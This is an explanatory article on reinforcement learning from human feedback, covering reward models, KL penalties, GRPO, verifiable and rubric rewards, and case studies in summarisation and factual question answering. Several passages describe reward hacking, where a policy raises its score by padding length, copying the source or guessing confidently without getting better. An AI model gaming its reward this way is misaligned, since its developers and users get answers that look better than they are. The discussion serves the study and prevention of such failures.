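# Can one procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback serve every task?

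## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works, and which parts can differ between tasks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. The developer uses those judgements to build a measure of how good an answer is, then adjusts the model until its answers score well. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful tone or a well-chosen example. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how it later spread to summarisation, question answering and following general instructions, and then to ChatGPT, which handles all of these kinds of request.

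The same model may write a poem and explain a drug interaction, and what makes the poem good has little to do with what makes the explanation good. A domain here means a kind of task or a field of knowledge with its own prompts and its own standard for a good answer. Whether one training procedure can serve every domain depends on what we mean by the procedure, which has several separable parts.

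### The procedure on one prompt

The standard version of the procedure comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. ChatGPT was trained in largely the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the kind of request InstructGPT was meant to handle with prompts such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career."

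GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the internet. Given the career prompt, such a model may well continue with more questions of the same sort. So the team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, and trained the model to reproduce those answers token by token. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. It trains the model to respond to a prompt with an answer.

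The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to the career prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. Each pair becomes one item of preference data, which records the prompt, the answer the contractor preferred and the answer the contractor rejected, but not the reason for the choice.

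From some 33,000 prompts with rankings of this kind the team fitted a reward model, a second language model whose final layer puts out a single number, the score of an answer. What links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

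Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose one list of career ideas scores 1.5 and another 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a judge will pick the higher-scoring list 73 times in 100. Training lowers the average, over all pairs, of the loss

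$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the judge picked the list that scored 1.5, the loss is 0.31. If the judge picked the other list, the loss is 1.31, and repeated updates move the two scores towards each other and eventually reverse their order.

As Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same 73%. The judge always compares answers to the same prompt, so the loss does not determine how the score of a poem should relate to the score of a medical answer. A poem and a medical answer that both score 1.5 may not be equally good.

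Not every judge would agree with a reward model's score. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The models did almost as well on the new contractors, but one company had recruited all of the contractors for the same job, so this is weaker evidence about judges with different training or instructions.

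In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes fresh answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The policy does not simply maximise the score. It maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and $\beta$ is a number that the developer sets. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the policy has become twice as likely as the starting model to write a certain list, the logarithm is 0.69, and $\beta$ times 0.69 comes off that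 list's reward.

The penalty exists because the reward model is an approximation, fitted to answers that earlier versions of the model wrote. It can give high scores to bad text that is far from those answers, and an optimiser will find such text if it exists. Raising the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure is called reward hacking. A large $\beta$ reduces this risk by keeping the policy near its starting point, where the scores are more reliable, but it also leaves less room for improvement.

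Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full GPT-3. However, the procedure lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation until the team mixed ordinary internet text back into the training data.

### Scoring each answer against its siblings

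InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs an extra network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, removed that network. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes for answer $i$ an advantage, a measure of how much better it is than the rest of its group:

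$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take four answers to a sum, one right with a reward of 1 and three wrong with 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes every token of the right answer more probable and every token of the others less so. A clipping rule stops any single update from gaining by a large change in a token's probability, and the KL penalty enters the objective directly instead of coming off the reward. In its own training run DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question and set $\beta$ to 0.04.

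The arithmetic matters for anyone who wants to train many domains in one run. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant that the reward model adds to all answers to a prompt, so the arbitrary gap between poem scores and medical scores drops out. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale as well: a reward that runs from 0 to 10 gives the same advantages as one that runs from 0 to 1. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a later report from the same company, subtracts the mean and omits the division, and then scale counts again. There is also a limit that no normalisation removes. If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing about quality. (The formula itself would then divide by zero, which is why Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*,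 add a small constant below the line.)

### Rewards that do not come from comparisons

GRPO needs a number for each answer, but that number can come from any source. Developers now combine human preferences with at least three other sources in training.

A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they cost almost nothing, return the same score every time and are harder for the policy to exploit than a fitted reward model. The guide also says that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. DeepSeek divided tasks along the same lines in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), using rules for mathematics and programming problems and a reward model for creative writing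 and other free-form answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even with a correctness check, developers must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each of which an answer meets or fails. In the simplest version, which *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) applies to the marking of essays, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

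$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For the career prompt a rubric might ask for five distinct ideas (weight 3), for steps that someone with a full-time job could take (weight 2) and for a sympathetic tone (weight 1). A list that meets the first and last of these earns 4/6, or 0.67.

In training at scale, whether the tone is sympathetic is usually decided by a judge model, a language model instructed to compare or grade answers. Judge models can also work without a rubric. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt for comparing two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, while disregarding their length. Human preference still shapes such a reward through the wording of the criteria and whatever the judge model absorbed in its own training,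 but the reward is now only as good as the judge.

Researchers have not settled how far these sources should replace fitted reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses no conventional reward models. On tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself grades answers against rubrics, and training improves both its grading and its answering. According to the report, this gives robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. But Lambert notes that judge models have tended to score lower than fitted reward models on the benchmarks built to test them. Combining reward sources is common. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba, describes a combination of rules, a judge model that sees a reference answer, and a reward model fitted to human preferences. A survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites one experiment in which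 combining checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either reward alone.

### What a developer can share or tune

A developer can keep four parts of the procedure the same across domains or vary them: the prompts, the judges and the question they are asked, the form of the reward, and the optimiser's settings.

The prompts determine which tasks the policy is trained on. InstructGPT took most of its prompts from OpenAI's customers, and in the data for its reward model 45.6% asked for generated text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% brainstorming and 4.2% summarisation. Another team might train on mathematics alone. Prompts can be chosen separately from the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), for example, started from one small base model and trained one version on mathematics prompts with a program checking the answers, another on mathematics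 prompts with a reward model scoring them, and further versions on web questions, on chat prompts and on mixtures.

The standard for ranking answers depends on both the judges and their instructions. InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could rank the same two answers to a risky request in opposite orders under the two sets of instructions. A team can therefore adapt the standard to a domain by hiring other judges, rewriting the instructions, or both.

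The reward may be a fitted score, a check, a rubric, a verdict from a judge model or some sum of these, and tasks can share part of it. *QUBRIC* (2026) adds two weighted fractions. The first is the fraction of criteria met on a global list, which covers safety, factual accuracy and formatting and applies to every prompt. The second is the fraction met on a list written for the individual prompt. Because each fraction runs from 0 to 1, a prompt with twelve criteria of its own counts for no more than a prompt with three.

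The optimiser's settings include $\beta$, the number of answers in a group, the clipping range and any penalty on length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. This is likely because checking the final answer produces fewer errors for the penalty to guard against. These settings are probably the least important of the four. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, accepts that algorithms can be tuned to a task but holds that the data they are given does most to determine success.

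### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that one RLHF procedure can serve every task could mean three things. It could mean that the same algorithm, such as GRPO, works for tasks as different as writing sonnets and writing software. It could mean that the same data and objectives work everywhere, so that one pool of prompts and one set of instructions for the judges are enough for all domains. Or it could mean that one trained reward model can reliably score answers in every domain.

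InstructGPT used a single algorithm, shared data and objectives, and a universal reward model. But a person may accept the single algorithm and reject the other two, and some large developers hold roughly that position. DeepSeek-V4's developers ran GRPO on every domain, with settings close to those of earlier work, but chose prompts and rewards separately for each domain. A team could also share a reward model without sharing objectives, by collecting medical comparisons from doctors and poetry comparisons from poets under separate instructions, then fitting one reward model to all of them. So evidence that tasks can share one of these components should not count as evidence that they can share another. For example, GRPO has improved both mathematics and conversation, but this doesn't show whether one reward model could have judged both.

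The first argument for sharing one procedure across tasks is that it saves money. Lambert writes that many open research groups could not afford data budgets of \$100,000 to \$1 million, and every separate reward needs data, maintenance and monitoring for reward hacking. *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Tencent, lists more than 30 scoring services for 16 kinds of task. One procedure is also simpler to run and repair. Users do not sort their requests by task. Someone might paste in a lease, ask for a summary, ask whether the landlord may keep the deposit and request a polite reply. A developer with a separate standard for each of these has to decide which one governs the answer. Nobody can list all future requests in advance either, but InstructGPT followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its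 training. Training on a broad mix of tasks may itself help. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' varied demonstrations did slightly better on customers' prompts than GPT-3 fine-tuned on either of two large collections of academic language tasks.

The argument for tuning the procedure to each domain is that domains differ in what counts as a good answer, who can judge it, and how answers go wrong. A single false step invalidates a proof, while a story has no correct version to compare it with. A contractor who can rank lists of career ideas may be unable to tell whether a dose is safe, and collecting more comparisons from the same contractor won't fix that. Models tend to invent details when working with long documents, so Tencent's team added a reward model that targets invented details. For prompts with many constraints, the team built tools that extract each constraint and test whether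 the answer satisfies it. A shared measure can also fail in one domain without anyone noticing. Summaries made up 4.2% of the customer prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model. If that model had done no better than chance on summaries and kept its 72.4% accuracy on everything else, its overall accuracy would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

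## Summarisation: rewarding faithful and complete short versions

A summary is easier to check than most answers, because all of its content should come from a source that the judge has at hand. Someone who doubts a figure in the summary of a lease can look up the clause without knowing any property law. But a summary has to leave things out, so two summaries can both be true and still differ in quality, and covering more usually makes a summary longer. The two main kinds of error are false statements and missing facts, and missing facts are harder to spot. A judge can catch a false statement by checking the summary line by line, but has to read the source with some care to notice that a fact is missing.

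*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which labellers had to choose between accuracy and coverage. A woman planning her wedding wrote on Reddit that she dreaded shopping for a dress and found it almost impossible to get her bridesmaids together. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she was afraid of bursting into tears in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary mentioned the dresses and the bridesmaids but described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not said. The other was accurate but mentioned only the tears and the mother-in-law, leaving out most of the post. Labellers preferred the first by four votes to three. A reward model fitted to many such votes learns how much weight the labellers gave to accuracy relative to coverage.

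### Sixty thousand comparisons and a model that copied

In an early OpenAI experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used one method to train the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on both style and summary tasks. In the style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and labellers picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. In the summary tasks, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and labellers picked the best of four summaries.

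Training models to write in a particular style took little data. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description, and models trained on 20,000 comparisons did about equally well. The summarisation models were trained on up to 60,000 comparisons and mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers preferred their output to summaries written by people in 96% of cases on Reddit and 84% on news, but slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries.

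Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only statements that the source supported. For a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so copying may simply have been the easiest way for the model to be accurate. The researchers also suspected that labellers worked quickly by checking for little besides copying, which is easy to spot. Rates of agreement fit that suspicion. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two labellers agreed 46% of the time, but a labeller and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time (chance would give 25%). On happiness the order was reversed, with 38% between labellers and 44% between a labeller and a researcher.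 The margins of error are wide, but the labellers' higher agreement with one another on summaries may reflect a shared habit that the researchers did not ask for.

The model trained on all 60,000 Reddit comparisons lost to the one trained on 30,000 in 60% of match-ups. The team collected twelve times as much data for summaries as for style, but that does not show that summaries need that much more. More labels of the same kind would probably have produced more copying. Summaries were also harder to label. A labeller can recognise a happy tone in a continuation of about 20 tokens, but judging a summary means reading up to 500 tokens of source and weighing several qualities against each other. Summaries also seemed to need fresher labels. Comparisons collected throughout training, on the current policy's own output, gave better summarisers than comparisons collected beforehand in roughly two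 cases out of three, while for style the timing made no difference.

The KL penalty also had a different role in each task. In the style tasks, labellers judged only the tone, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty can also keep a summary fluent, but it sets no standard for which facts to include.

### Closer supervision of the labellers

A year later, several of the same researchers returned to Reddit posts with about the same amount of data, 64,832 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues mainly changed how they managed the labellers. New recruits went through paid training that immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, paid them by the hour rather than per item, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers wrote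 down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The team also collected comparisons in large batches between model training runs, which left time to catch bad labelling.

The researchers defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who will never read the original. Their instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. On a sample of paired comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

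This time copying did not dominate, and by one measure of overlap with the source, the larger model (6.7 billion parameters) copied slightly less after training on feedback than before. Judgements of copied text also changed. In 2019 labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary in 97% of cases, but in 2020 such extracts did poorly. Supervision cannot explain all of this, because the models were also larger, the team had filtered the posts, and training began from a model already fine-tuned on human summaries. In 2019 that fine-tuning had by itself cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit to 6%. But the number of labels cannot explain the difference, since the two experiments used similar numbers of comparisons and an almost identical algorithm.

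A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated such summaries. Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Feedback improved all four, coverage the most. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback earned a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 23% for the human-written summaries. These ratings were used only for evaluation, and the reward model was trained only on labellers' overall choices between summaries.

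Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries. The task capped summaries at 48 tokens, and the trained models wrote close to the cap. When the researchers controlled for length, the larger model's win rate against human summaries fell by about five points, to around 65%, and length accounted for about a third of its lead over the imitation-trained model. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When people made small edits to improve a summary and the edits made it longer, the reward model scored the improved version higher about 89% of the time, as often as human judges preferred it. When the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only about 65% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

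Stiennon and colleagues also tested how strongly a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its summaries get worse. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with human summaries. Quality rose at first and then fell, although the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. At the weakest penalties, the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones labellers liked less. Optimising for ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a human-written summary, stopped improving quality sooner and at a lower level. A team therefore can't choose the strength of the penalty from the reward score alone and needs people to judge summaries from several settings.

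### From Reddit posts to news articles

The same paper contains an early test of whether a summariser trained on one kind of text can handle another. The researchers gave news articles to models that had learned only from Reddit, and labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Summary of a news article | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
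| 6.7B model trained on Reddit feedback | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model fine-tuned on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Written by people | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model's summaries were rated nearly as highly as those of an equally large model trained on news, with about half as many tokens per summary. Longer summaries might have done better still, since the feedback model's own summaries scored 0.87 points higher for each extra 100 characters. But they varied little in length, so extending this trend to longer summaries is a guess. The reward model also transferred to news, where it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement among the labellers themselves.

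The bottom row makes the result less impressive, because three copied sentences beat every model and the human writers. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article. These summaries were written as highlights for a website, often for readers who had already seen the headline. The news-trained model had learned to imitate them, so it was not hard to match.

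Even the small step from posts to news required new instructions. The team told labellers to care less about smooth sentences and about matching the purpose of the original, which had mattered for posts asking for advice. The experiment is good evidence that one reward model can cover two kinds of short everyday prose that any careful reader can judge, but much weaker evidence about hospital records.

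### Rewarding faithfulness, coverage and length separately

When an overall choice doesn't show the reasons behind it, a team can ask for them. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on only 100 summaries of Reddit posts. A language model used each comment to rewrite the summary 20 times, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the rewrite closest to what the comment asked for. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, against 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The test covered only 100 posts, and the rewriting model, InstructGPT, had already learned from many thousands of rankings. The figure of 100 therefore isn't directly comparable with 60,000, but it suggests that the amount of data a task needs depends on how much information each judgement contains.

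Another approach builds preference data around one quality. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, generated two similarly worded summaries of each source, scored both with two automatic measures of factual accuracy, and kept the pair only if the measures agreed on which summary was more accurate. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model. On Reddit posts, this raised a third accuracy measure, AlignScore, for all four models they tried. The score for BART, a small model, rose from 84.9 to 94.2. Training on overall human preferences lowered AlignScore for all three models tested. BART's score fell to 73.1, while a newer Llama model's fell only from 91.4 to 90.2.

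That seems to conflict with the 2020 human ratings, in which feedback improved accuracy. The models and measures differ, and a second automatic measure rose for one of the three models, so the conflict is unresolved. The drawback of the narrower reward is clearer. When ChatGPT judged overall quality, summaries from the models trained for accuracy won only 39–43% of comparisons against those from models trained on overall preferences. Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT for its reasons and found that the winning summaries contained more detail, while their own models had left out details they might have got wrong.

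A reward for coverage alone fails in the other direction. *MaxIM* (2026) combines a reward for how informative a summary is with a reward for consistency and one for success at the task. Without the consistency term, the rate of contradictions on real chatbot conversations rose from 4.27% to 6.48%, because a speculative claim can look as informative as a true one. Coverage also has no natural stopping point, since a copy of the source covers everything. *SUMONE* (2026), on summaries that serve as an AI agent's memory, therefore charges for length:

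$$R(S) = Q(S) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

Here $|S|$ is the length of summary $S$, $L_{\max}$ is the length scale and $\lambda$ is the weight of the length penalty. To compute $Q$, a model reconstructs hidden passages of the agent's history from the summary. A judge model then measures recall (how much of each passage was recovered) and precision (how much of the reconstruction is correct), and $Q$ is the average of their sum. Suppose a summary of length $L_{\max}/2$ achieves recall of 0.7 and precision of 0.8, and one of length $L_{\max}$ achieves 0.8 on both. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the shorter summary scores higher, at 1.3 against 1.2. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the longer one scores higher, at 1.5 against 1.45. The right choice of $\lambda$ depends on what the reader would lose if a detail were missing.

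### Whose omissions matter

Medical summaries can leave out a great deal of information. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five invented statements. In a separate evaluation of emergency department summaries, omissions and invented statements were almost equally common.

To find omissions, a system first needs a way to identify what is important. Lin and colleagues used data from 5,000 hospital admissions to train a small model to predict which sentences of the notes a clinician would carry over into the summary. For a new patient, the system ranks all the sentences, takes the top 100, and uses a language model to check whether the AI-written summary covers each one. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked gaps for each of 25 admissions, and at least one of them confirmed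 56% as meaningful omissions. The figure was 33% when a general-purpose language model was used to identify what was important.

This is a good argument for tuning the standard to the profession, but its members don't always agree. Both clinicians confirmed only 28% of the gaps, and half of the confirmed omissions had the support of just one. The system also learned from internal medicine at a single hospital, so it will treat whatever clinicians there habitually leave out as unimportant. Lin and colleagues suggest using their detector to revise summaries, but they did not train a summariser with it.

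*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) trains a summarisation model for discharge instructions. The method detects invented details in a draft, revises the draft to reduce them, and treats the revision as the preferred answer, so no clinician has to label pairs. Such pairs teach the model to avoid false statements, but they would do little to teach it to restore an omitted detail, such as a drug allergy.

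Legal summaries pose a further difficulty because readers in the same profession want different facts. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two language models summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court for a judge, for the lawyers on each side, or for no particular reader. Summaries for the parties' lawyers included fewer of the relevant facts than neutral ones did, and three legally trained annotators saw the same pattern in a sample of ten cases. One model's summaries for defence lawyers averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its neutral summaries of criminal cases, yet they covered fewer facts because they focused on arguments and rebuttals, as the prompt had asked. A defence lawyer preparing an appeal may want that focus, but a judge may find it misleading. If annotators compare two such summaries without being told who the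 reader is, each may imagine a different reader.

### When the judge has not read the source

The Reddit experiments excluded posts longer than 512 tokens, so a labeller could read the whole source in a couple of minutes. The Swiss decisions averaged about 2,900 words in criminal cases and 4,100 in private law, and the hospital admissions averaged about 580 sentences of notes. Lin and colleagues could not have clinicians read entire records, so they know how many of the flagged gaps were real but not how many omissions the system missed.

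A labeller under the same pressure will compare the two summaries with each other instead of with the source. False statements are still fairly easy to catch, since the labeller can search the record for a suspicious claim. An omission becomes visible only if the other summary includes the missing fact, so if both leave it out, the labeller penalises neither. Likewise, when every summary in a GRPO group omits the allergy, the omission has no effect on any advantage. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the labels contain no information about the missing fact.

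One remedy is to have an expert read each source once and list the facts that a summary must contain. The list then serves as a rubric for any number of summaries, so nobody has to reread the source for each comparison. A language model could draw up the list more cheaply, but the 33% in the clinicians' review is a reason to be cautious about relying on a model to choose which facts matter.

Another remedy is to test what a reader could still do with the summary. *DistillNote* (2025) measured how well heart failure could be predicted from clinical summaries instead of full notes. The summaries were 36–79% shorter, and predictions based on them scored only 1.2–4.0% lower on a standard measure of accuracy. But such a test only checks for facts that help predict the chosen outcome, so a summary could leave out an allergy and still pass.

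### Choices for a team, and signs of a wrong one

A team training a summariser can probably reuse an existing algorithm, and for short everyday texts perhaps an existing reward model as well. But it has to decide for itself who will read the summaries and which facts those readers need. Those decisions determine the instructions to labellers, how heavily to penalise length, and whether labellers can judge coverage from the source or need a list of required facts. If false statements and omissions do very different amounts of harm, as in medicine, it is safer to have labellers judge each separately than make one overall choice, because the team can then decide how much weight to give each.

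Copying shows up as a rising share of summary sentences taken whole from the source. This can be acceptable for news articles, whose openings are often decent summaries. It is a warning sign when labellers also favour the opening sentences of texts that do not begin with their main point, because the labellers may be rewarding what is easy to verify.

If a model's lead over its rivals shrinks after an adjustment for length, its summaries are probably padded. A team can also test whether the reward model favours padding before using it for training, by scoring summaries that are longer but no better. When Stiennon and colleagues compared a post's title with the same title written twice, their larger reward model scored the single title higher only 58% of the time.

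Missing facts are the hardest errors to spot, because accuracy scores can improve while coverage gets worse. To detect them, someone who knows the field has to read a sample of the sources in full and list the essential facts before seeing any summary. The number of those facts that appear in the summaries then measures coverage.

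## Factual question answering: rewarding truth, detail and admitted ignorance

Unlike someone judging a summary, someone judging the answer to a factual question often has no source to check it against and may not know the answer. Suppose a user asks when a minor nineteenth-century composer died. One answer gives an exact date, a cause of death and the name of a cemetery, while the other gives only a probable decade, the 1870s. A judge who doesn't know will be tempted to choose the first, because people who know a subject can usually supply details and sound sure of them. A reward model trained on many such choices learns to score detail and confidence highly, even when the answer is wrong.

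Judge models can make the same choice. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, with ordinary models from the same developers. GPT-4o preferred the answers of the reasoning model QwQ-32B to those of Qwen2.5-32B in 68% of comparisons, yet a web search supported only 38% of QwQ's factual claims, against 51% of Qwen2.5's. GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3 in 55% of comparisons, although R1 made fewer supported claims and a larger share of its claims lacked support. These results show that a judge can prefer the less accurate answer overall. The prompt asked GPT-4o which answer followed the request better, so it might have noticed the errors if asked to look for them.

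*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that RLHF rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and counts this among the causes of overconfidence. But preferences carry some information about truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that RLHF has reduced some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Many judges would recognise these as false. They are much less likely to recognise a wrong date for an obscure person, and obscure facts are the ones models invent most often. By the same paper's analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has learned only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

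An early remedy was to give the judges sources. WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web, quoted passages from the pages it used, so the people comparing its answers could check claims against the quotations. This made their job more like judging a summary. But the quoted page may be wrong, and the model chooses which passages to quote.

### What "I don't know" should earn

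A question with one short answer doesn't need preference judgments, because a program can compare the model's answer with a known one. This verifiable reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. If $p$ is the chance that the model's best guess is right, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a blind guess at a birthday, right once in 365 times, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine also gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

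They propose that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1, while "I don't know" still earns 0. The average score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle figure as 2.) With a cost of 3, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

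The penalty for wrong answers can change which of two models scores higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the paper, reports results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. But if each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. If each error loses 3 points, the scores are −201 and −56. A model that never answered would score 0, higher than both models under either penalty.

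Neither model was told of any penalty, but telling models about one does not solve the problem. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the work, reports tests of four leading models of late 2025 with the scoring rule added to each SimpleQA question. All four still scored below zero at the thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no scoring rule in the question, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. A team choosing between models on accuracy alone would therefore reject the safeguard, even though it reduces errors.

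Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for tests, but a team can also use it as a training reward. An equivalent version gives 1 point for a right answer, $t$ points for abstaining and 0 for an error. At $t = 0.75$, these scores are 1, 0.75 and 0, while the rule itself gives 1, 0 and −3. Multiplying the first set of scores by 4 and subtracting 3 gives the second. GRPO in its original form cancels such differences in scale and offset, so both versions produce the same advantages.

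In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a reward of this type. For short questions, a right answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. A guess therefore has a higher expected reward than a refusal whenever its chance of being right exceeds the threshold of 0.1. Even with this low threshold, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on the quiz questions of TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, where it knew almost nothing, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and right answers from 2.7% to 1.8%.

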